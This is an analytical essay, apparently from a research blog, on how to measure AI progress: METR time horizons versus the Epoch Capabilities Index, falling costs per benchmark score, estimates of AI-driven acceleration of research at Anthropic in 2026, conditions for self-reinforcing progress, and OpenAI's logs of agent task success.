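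Opus 4.6 was above the trend, and its horizon is very uncertain. At 80 percent success, it added only about 40 percent as much as all earlier AI had. But the step from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 also exceeded all earlier progress, at both success rates and with narrower confidence intervals. Any exponential produces this result. If the horizon h doubles in D months, then h(t) − h(t − D) = h(t − D), so the last D months add exactly as much as all the time before them. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues report, any four months add more to the horizon than all the time before them.

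Counting in doublings, which amounts to taking logarithms, removes the oddity.

| Model | Horizon | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 56.5 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 293 minutes | 233 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 426 | 1.3 |

The step to Opus 4.6 is now about a fifth as large as the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, which seems far more plausible. The explosion also disappears, and progress is a steady 3.3 doublings a year.

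The example is a good argument against treating minutes of horizon as amounts of capability. People can sometimes be confident which of two gaps is larger even without a scale, and hardly anyone thinks that one upgrade was a bigger advance than the invention of computers and language models. But the example doesn't show that the logarithm is the right scale, since many other conversions would also shrink the last step.

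### Why human time might grow exponentially

A better argument for the logarithm comes from how long people take. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty:

T = k × 2^(d − a)

Suppose a person needs time T = k × 2^(d − a) to complete a task, where d is the task's difficulty, a is the person's ability and k is a constant. Each extra unit of difficulty doubles the time, and each extra unit of ability halves it. If an AI system of ability C passes half the tasks of difficulty C, its horizon is the time people need for those tasks, k × 2^(C − a). Each unit of ability the system gains doubles its horizon, so steady improvement looks exponential when measured in human time.

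Research on people gives this some support. Psychologists generally find that completion times differ by multiples, and they commonly model ability and difficulty as factors that multiply the time. METR's timings of its contractors vary similarly. The formula also implies that a task's length depends on who is timed. A two-hour task could become a one-hour task if METR recruited more able people, or a four-hour task if it recruited less able ones. Either change would multiply every horizon by the same factor, so it would not change the doubling time.

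That last implication can be tested. If several groups of people do the same tasks, the ratio between their times should be the same on short tasks as on long ones. Witkin, the critic of METR's graph, expects specialists' lead to grow with task length instead.

The formula would also explain why the two charts look so different. METR's success curve depends on log h − log t, and the ECI's depends on C − D, so the logarithm of the horizon in one formula corresponds to capability in the other. Lewis found that this logarithm closely follows the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, with each doubling of the horizon adding about 6 percentage points. A model that completes 70 percent of the tasks therefore has roughly ten times the horizon of one that completes 50 percent, though few employers would consider an engineer with the higher score ten times as good.

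He accepts that the numbers can support the other reading. Time may be what matters, and our sense of difficulty may compress it, as our ears compress loudness. Even on a logarithmic scale, equal steps aren't perfectly equal in difficulty, since Nguyen and Fithian found an easy stretch between two and 30 minutes. Their revised curve predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. Neither calculation uses release dates, so the exponential growth of horizons over time is still a real finding, whatever it implies about capability.

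### The ECI's steps are partly an assumption

The ECI's equal steps depend on the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses to convert scores into capability. The index is therefore not necessarily a safer guide, even though its chart produces no absurd comparisons between versions.

Chess Elo ratings use such a curve. A 100-point lead gives a player about a 64 percent chance of winning, ignoring draws, whether both players are beginners or masters. A rating point therefore represents the same difference in skill everywhere on the scale, as long as skill means the ability to win games.

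An ECI point has no such fixed meaning, because benchmarks differ in slope. A gain of 10 points multiplies a model's odds of success (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8 on ARC-AGI.

The choice of curve has a limited effect. Ho and colleagues, who designed the index, also tried a straight line cut off at the top and bottom, and it fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve. Lewis concedes that another common curve would change the fine detail but leave the overall picture much the same. He also replaced each model's ECI with its rank, which discards the size of the gaps between models, and the ranks still had a correlation of about 0.97 with the original scores.

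Larger disagreements appear across a wide range of ability.

| Way of judging | GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Time horizon in minutes | About 30 times as large |
| Original version of the ECI | Possibly twice as large |
| Many people's impressions | Smaller |

Ho and colleagues suggest that people were less impressed by GPT-5 because so many good models had come out in between, or that the index had too little data on early models. Lewis thinks a one-point gain on the index never represented the same amount of improvement across such a wide range.

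### A bend where two sets of tests meet

Both the ECI and the time horizon start rising faster in 2024, but they may not independently confirm an acceleration, because Lewis suspects that they share a flaw. Each combines easier tests with harder ones, and the same gain in ability may raise the score more when it is measured on the harder tests.

Scores on long tasks probably rise more steeply because those tasks consist of many steps. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will get ten in a row right 35 percent of the time. If it improves to 95 percent per step, that rises to 60 percent, so a gain of 5 percentage points per step becomes a gain of 25 on a ten-step task.

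METR's shortest tasks are single software actions, which make up roughly the easiest quarter of its collection, and most of the rest come from a separate set of longer tasks. Suppose ability rises at a constant rate, adding 6 points a year to a model's total score while models are working through the short tasks and 12 points a year once they reach the long ones. If the horizon doubles with every 6 points, it doubles once a year at first and twice a year later, so the chart bends upward even though ability is rising at the same rate throughout.

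METR's data fit this explanation fairly well. Total scores start rising faster at about 25 percent, which is where the short tasks run out. In METR's original paper, the trend was steeper when METR used only the set of longer tasks. The explanation also shows why Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR counted its failed short tasks as passes, because one curve has to fit a shallow set and a steep set at once.

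The argument is weaker for the ECI. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, but Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's slope separately, so a difference in steepness needn't create a false bend. A false bend could still appear if the benchmarks' curves also differ in shape, or if the mix of skills changed. The second possibility is quite plausible, because many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models. An index that gives such tests more weight will tend to show reasoning models pulling ahead.

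Epoch AI's other two indexes provide a rough check. WeirdML, a single test with a fairly shallow slope, showed no acceleration. The mathematics index combines one older, shallower benchmark with several steeper ones. Lewis thinks its bend is smaller than the ECI's, though he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

He calls the case "far from conclusive". Newer benchmarks could be steeper while the ECI still measured capability correctly. Older ones might also look shallow only because most of the models tested on them score near the top, where scores hardly move. He considered recalculating the index from earlier or later benchmarks alone but decided against it, because the smaller data set would be so noisy that failing to find a bend would prove little.

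A more informative test would run models from before and after 2024 on the same set of problems, including some that the newest models still fail and some that the oldest pass. Researchers could estimate METR's trend from the longer tasks alone and check whether its slope still changes in 2024. The oldest models pass almost none of those tasks, so the comparison would have to start around GPT-4.

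In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 bend in the ECI came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no bend until late 2025. If a join between easy and hard tests caused the bend, every company's models should appear to speed up when they pass the level of capability where the tests join. Anthropic reached an ECI of 130, near the level where the industry's trend bent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, and seems to have continued at its old pace for over a year. This is evidence against the idea that a join alone produced the bend, although the data for single companies are sparse. It is weaker evidence against a shift toward reasoning tests, which would have favoured OpenAI because it released reasoning models first.

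If the bend is an artefact, progress may have been steady throughout. The slower pace from before 2024 would not necessarily be the true one, because the later doubling time still describes how quickly models advance through long technical tasks.

### What people can measure without a perfect scale

Several readers answered that the problem is familiar and manageable. One commented that nearly everybody who works on these measures already agrees with Lewis. Another was confident that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, just as linear growth in chess ratings is exponential growth in the odds of winning. That agrees with Lewis's opening claim and makes the conflict between the two charts less worrying. It also means that the charts can't count as independent evidence of a change of pace.

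Task time and money have real units, even if capability may not, and employers pay for labour by the hour. Lewis agrees that economic measures are probably the least bad, because the amount people will pay for a better model shows what it is worth to them. But he doubts that horizons correspond neatly to economic value. As horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's estimates of AI's effect on developers' speed moved only from about 20 percent slower to 20 percent faster, with many caveats.

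*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a similar gap. At 80 percent success, horizons inferred from models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A constant gap wouldn't affect the doubling time, but Naam reports that this one is widening.

Measuring a trend in real units doesn't make it safe to extrapolate, either. One reader who likes revenue as a measure noted that if Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at its current rate, the company will earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

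Practical thresholds can be checked without an index of capability, so they don't depend on its steps being equal. The AI Futures Project defines one milestone as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Another reader recommended similarly narrow questions, such as how likely a system is to solve a problem that takes a skilled person a week.

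Forecasting when AI will cross a threshold is harder, because it requires assuming that something will stay constant. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, horizons will reach a working month around September 2027. If horizons instead grow by a constant number of hours each month, at the average rate between February (12 hours, for Opus 4.6) and November (27 hours), they will take about seven years to get there. The record of past horizons strongly favours the first assumption, but it doesn't prove that a doubling is a natural unit of capability.

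### The falling cost of a fixed score

An observer can also measure progress by choosing a score and tracking the cost of reaching it, rather than tracking how much the best model has improved. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study that does this for five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost of a given score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

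Measuring the cost of reaching a fixed score avoids much of the difficulty with scales. The test only has to rank models well enough to show whether one reached the score, and the result is in dollars, which have equal steps and a true zero. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. This fall was unusually steep, since at the average rate the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

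| Prices measured | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Game-based puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| When a model first reaches a score | 66% | 75-fold |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. The measured fall in price also depends heavily on the chosen test and score. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found price falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found a 24.5-fold fall on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

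A 13-fold annual fall in cost is very fast, but it isn't acceleration on a logarithmic scale, and coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since November 2021. This rate also doesn't measure how quickly the best models are improving, because the cost of reaching today's scores could keep falling every year even if companies stopped producing better models. A 725-fold fall in cost doesn't make a model 725 times as capable, since the comparison is between models with the same score.

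One reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors cover AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may come from a subsidy rather than better technology. Another, Mira, wanted to measure the cost of a completed piece of work, including retries and human checking, and expected that cost to fall much more slowly.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) supports Mira's suspicion. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with 4,605 benchmark scores. The price of the same model fell by 0.10 log points a year, or about 10 percent. The quality-adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, roughly halving annually. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' use of text grew faster than the price of that text fell. Halving each year is also far slower than Epoch AI's 13-fold fall, probably in part because Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score,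 while Zhu's index covers the wider market.

Zhu then removed the benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into models' training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders, but the estimated yearly change in price moved by 0.49 log points, two-thirds the size of the original fall.

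## Anthropic's measured speed-up in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that scored far above the company's trend. Staff were already using Anthropic's models for much of their research, so observers wondered whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. In November an outside team concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

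Anthropic tracks its models on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic started with Epoch AI's software and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data. The internal and public results overlap too little for AECI scores to be directly comparable with scores on the original index.

### The jump at Mythos Preview

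Anthropic fitted a straight line to eight of its leading models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the usual error.

How much one such result changes the measured pace depends on how much history the calculation includes. Suppose the eight earlier models came out three months apart, exactly on the line, and Mythos Preview followed three months later. Refitting the line to all nine models raises the slope from 13.6 to 15.1 points a year, or 11 percent. Measuring only from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview gives 37 points a year, 2.7 times the old pace. Replacing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.7 in that last calculation gives 18 points a year.

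The simplest explanation for the jump is the model's size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus tier. If Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing power to train it, the gain may have been a single step, after which progress would return to a slower pace. This would also explain why Opus 4.7, from the smaller tier, was back on the trend line. The same analysis suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would exaggerate the jump.

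Opus 4.7, the next model after Mythos Preview, is weaker evidence on whether AI was helping with the research. Even if Mythos Preview greatly sped up Anthropic's work, Opus 4.7 probably came too soon to show the benefit. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) expects a fairly long delay between a model becoming available and its effects on later models.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with OpenAI, whose models began improving twice as fast in 2024. Nostalgebraist argues that if coding agents had then doubled the industry's pace again, its best scores should by now be rising at about four times the original rate, and they aren't. Each company seems to have sped up once, so nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from the same large-scale training in reasoning as OpenAI's, a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024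 were too weak.

A change in which company leads can look like acceleration in the industry's revenue. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the total rose.

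Chance was a reasonable explanation in April, when there was only one high result. Later models made that explanation much less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone still fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, but that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that pattern.

### What Anthropic counts

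Anthropic has also published figures on how much work its staff and models do.

| Period | Code merged per person per day |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times the 2021–2024 level |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2024 level |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times the 2024 level |

The last figure comes from an October securities filing and uses a different baseline, so the rise from 8 to 45 is only approximate. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that the same filing puts Claude's share of September's code contributions at over 90 percent. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August the company had said only a "large majority".

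Anthropic estimated in a September post that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data is a weak basis for extrapolation, particularly if Anthropic started with the work that was easiest to hand over.

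That work was probably coding and running experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals. A company could therefore hand over most of its coding and many of its experiments while people still decided what to try.

### From eight times the code to a faster researcher

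Lines of code measure activity, much as Cyc's assertions did. Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the second-quarter figure might mean for research in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026). The simplest version treats a researcher's output as a product of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and meetings:

Y = N^β × O^(1−β)

N is the amount of code, O is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

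This formula fixes how well code can substitute for other work. Kwa also tried a more general formula, in which this varies with a parameter, σ. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more thinking, whereas when σ is high, a researcher can replace much of the thinking with code, for example by trying every option instead of choosing one.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's output |
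|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The answer hardly depends on σ because researchers adjust how they spend their time. If σ is 0.5, they shift time from coding to other work, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if each hour of coding became 23 times as productive. If σ is 2, they spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour accounts for the same amount of code.

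The agreement is partly luck, because the first-order effect of σ disappears when code output has risen by a factor of e², about 7.4, which is close to 8. At 45 times the code, the same formulas give 3.7 times the output if σ is 0.5 and 12 times if σ is 2. The third-quarter figure is therefore much less informative than the second-quarter one, even before allowing for its different baseline.

Kwa's estimate also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code. If AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, researchers' output rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1. But AI's verbosity probably doesn't explain most of the growth since late 2025, because AI was already writing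 most of the code by then.

Some of the new code may also be extras that nobody would have written by hand. Researchers may also code with AI more than the research needs because they enjoy it, which would violate the model's assumption that they divide their time optimally.

Kwa estimates a speed-up of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, and says that others at METR disagree. A reader of Kwa's post on the forum LessWrong said their team could now test many more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. If research works the same way, eight times the code could mean many more failed experiments and only slightly more discoveries. Kwa's model allows for diminishing value from extra code, but it can't show how much a shortage of good ideas limits research at Anthropic.

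### From a faster researcher to faster AI progress

Researchers spend part of a project waiting for computers. Suppose a new model takes 12 months, with six months of staff work and six months of experiments and training runs that can't overlap with that work. If AI makes the staff four times as fast, their part takes a month and a half and the project takes seven and a half months, so progress is 1.6 times as fast. Even if the staff worked instantly, the experiments and training runs would still take six months, so progress would only double.

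In practice, faster staff can plan their experiments better and get more from the same machines. Kwa uses a softer rule from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is roughly (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. With computing power unchanged, researchers who work 2.83 times as fast make research 1.77 times as fast, and they would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double its pace. Kwa's estimate is of the speed of researchers rather than of research, so it is compatible with Anthropic's April statement that the speed-up from AI was "well short of" a doubling.

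In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026), Cotra reasoned in the opposite direction, inferring researchers' speed-up from a doubling of overall progress. Cotra didn't take part in METR's study of Anthropic.

The first step is to separate better algorithms from bigger training runs. Capability depends on both, but Cotra assumes that AI speeds up only algorithmic progress. Algorithms then have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. With the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the required speed-up is 3.2 times. Cotra puts it at about 2.5 to 3 times and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

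The second step separates labour from the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour speed-up must be the square of the speed-up in discovery, so doubling the rate of discovery takes a fourfold speed-up in labour and tripling it takes a ninefold one. Cotra then raises the labour estimate to about tenfold, as if every employee had ten days for each day that passed outside, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match.

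The match is weak support, because people judge their own speed-ups poorly and the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of discovery would require staff to work 4.8 times as fast, rather than nine times. With either weight, AI progress speeds up by much less than the people working on it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

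METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, used evidence that outsiders rarely see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

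The team saw scores for unreleased models, but it didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
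| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, which is almost two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. The statistical interval doesn't include 1, which would mean no speed-up, but one of the other analyses comes close to it. dprkay replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos Preview doesn't fit well by itself, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well.

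METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's early scores may be too low, making its later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so that competitors' scores overstate their progress. Nostalgebraist's account suggests a third explanation, that other companies accelerated before October 2025. According to dprkay, Anthropic's recent rate is about 29 points a year. If that rate applies to both comparisons, the earlier rate was about 15 points a year for Anthropic alone and 21 for the whole industry. Anthropic would then have roughly doubled its own rate while raising the industry's by much less.

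METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It also thinks that factors other than AI influenced the first rise in late 2025, which is consistent with nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration began. Without people, AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported early signs that it might soon.

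Readers can't check how METR arrived at the 80 percent. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say that it had seen this evidence and which conclusions depended on it. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR.

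The public case therefore rests on the AECI and on METR's judgement. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. An unexpected result is less likely to come from wishful analysis. But METR depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose some of it by criticising redactions. It disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

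The AECI also has limits. Anthropic's newest models already score near the top of many of its benchmarks, and most of these tests have clear answers. METR is uncertain how these scores relate to broader ability in the real world.

### The August statement and the November decision

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI's research work is a plausible cause, as opposed to extra computing power or other inputs. The company's statements moved toward this threshold during 2026.

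| Date | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|
| April | The speed-up from AI was well short of a sustained doubling |
| August, public report | Research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| August, private report | The central estimate was just below two, and more than two was plausible |
| Early November | The company might imminently meet the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
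| 10 November | The company had met the threshold |

The private August report is known through METR's second publication of 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

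METR had reason to care about the wording, because its review in May had criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. In November METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. With a margin of error as wide as METR's, nobody could tell 1.97 from 2.03, so a yes-or-no statement gave a false impression of precision. Anthropic had disclosed a lot of the surrounding detail without having to, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful for it.

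Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains how Anthropic could clear Mythos 5.2 one day and announce the next that the threshold had been met. The clearance concerned a single model, while the announcement relied on the overall pace of progress and on expected future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because it covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one. The announcement therefore adds little evidence about how fast progress had been.

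Cotra read METR's report and the policy as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Whether it had depends on how much of the speed-up must come from AI under the policy. If total progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. That meets a threshold that requires a plausible link to AI, but falls just short of one that requires AI to supply the whole doubling.

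Anthropic's incentives don't clearly favour reporting fast or slow progress. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress might attract investors. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, which made evidence of a doubled pace awkward.

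### When a speed-up feeds itself

A speed-up feeds itself if better AI makes research faster and that research improves AI enough to raise the pace again. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some people expect this to bring rapid acceleration, while others see AI as one more software tool for research. The disagreement is largely about how quickly ideas become harder to find.

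Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson state the condition for accelerating progress in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume AI does all the research and the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles. Software of twice the quality does research twice as fast, so if r is above 1, each doubling of quality takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, faster research can't keep up with the growing difficulty, and each doubling takes longer.

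If experiments also need computing power, r has to be higher for progress to accelerate. Let a be the weight of labour in research. With fixed computing power, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1/a. The following times assume that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Months for three doublings if only labour matters | Months if labour and fixed computing power matter equally |
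|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 12, 34, 96 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 12, 17, 24 |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 12, 12, 12 |
| 4 | 12, 7.1, 4.2 | 12, 10, 8.5 |

An r of 2 produces rapid acceleration in one column and none in the other, so disagreements about how much experiments limit research matter as much as disagreements about r.

Neither column describes Anthropic in 2026, since people still choose most research goals and computing power keeps growing. Kwa says computing power triples every year, which at a weight of 0.45 raises research input 1.6-fold a year without any help from AI. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while AI made staff 3.5 times as fast, research input would be 5.1 times as large, but AI would account for only a factor of two. Such growth in computing power can sustain a steady pace of progress for as long as companies can pay for it. To raise the pace year after year,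 it would have to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

A single improvement in researchers' speed gives only a temporary boost. Suppose research effort and the quality of AI software both double every year, with r equal to 1. Then a new tool multiplies effort by four once, after which effort goes on doubling every year as before.

| Year after the new tool | Doublings of software quality that year |
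|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 |

Software stays ahead of where it would have been, but its rate of improvement falls back toward one doubling a year. To keep the rate at two doublings a year, AI would have to multiply effort by 2 at the start, 4 after one year, 8 after two and 16 after three. Cotra makes the same point about Anthropic, where the number of human researchers is growing about as fast as before. If the company has kept up a doubled pace for a year, mainly because of AI, then AI's contribution has probably been growing throughout.

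That much growth is enough to sustain a doubled pace, but continuing acceleration would require AI's contribution to grow faster still. Cotra thinks this could happen and that merely extending the trend would bring superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although the analysis isn't public. The AECI data fit a single change of pace about as well as the first of several. If a late start on reasoning training caused much of the first rise, as nostalgebraist suspects, that part of the rise can't happen again.

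New scores will distinguish the two possibilities only slowly. At a steady 29 points a year, Anthropic's best model should gain about 14.5 AECI points in six months. If the pace instead doubles evenly over the coming year, it should gain about 18. That 3.6-point difference is smaller than the jump with Mythos Preview, so a single unusually large model could produce it.

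## OpenAI's records of research done by its agents

METR had to leave most of its best evidence about Anthropic out of its report. OpenAI has published some evidence of this kind about itself, including how often AI agents finish the research tasks its staff give them. OpenAI estimates that agents working without help completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour tasks in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March.

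The figures come from two 2026 reports, both titled *Research acceleration*. OpenAI published the first, subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", on 6 September. It explains how the company judged success. The second, subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed on 18 November with newer figures and an updated method.

### How OpenAI scored the work

Researchers gave these tasks to coding agents, which can write and run programs for long periods. "Researcher" covers anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage projects. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to look for evidence of whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and chart points that represented fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

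In September, a task could count as a success even if a researcher had stepped in to help. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November figures, which count only tasks that agents completed without intervention.

| Estimated human time | March | October | Change in the odds of success |
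|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

Measured by the odds of success, agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, although their success rates rose by similar amounts, 22 percentage points on the longer tasks and 23 on the shorter ones.

Success rates varied even more by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

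### What the logs add, and how they can mislead

Unlike most benchmarks, OpenAI's logs cover work that somebody needed, in the company's own code and on its own machines. They also record how often people had to step in, which test scores don't measure. Such records are better evidence than another programming test of whether agents can take over part of a company's research.

But researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change. If an agent succeeds at 50 percent of routine three-hour tasks and 10 percent of unusual ones, its overall success rate is about 23 percent when a third of its assignments are routine and 46 percent when nine-tenths are. The whole measured rise could therefore have come from researchers learning what agents are good at, with no improvement in the agents.

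A change in the mix of tasks can also make improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose the agent improves to 80 percent on routine tasks and 30 percent on unusual ones, and researchers respond by giving it mostly unusual work. If one task in five is now routine, its overall success rate is 40 percent. If half its earlier tasks were routine, its overall rate was 30 percent before, so the rate rose by only 10 points even though the agent improved by 20 to 30 points on each kind of task.

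OpenAI's September report contains evidence of both effects. Researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Agents were also doing much more monitoring of training runs, the work they later did best. At November's success rates, moving a tenth of all assignments from serving code to monitoring would raise overall success by 5.4 points. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this distortion, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Staff had also moved into safety research after a July security incident, which may have changed the mix of tasks again. OpenAI cautions that the rise in success can't be attributed to capability alone.

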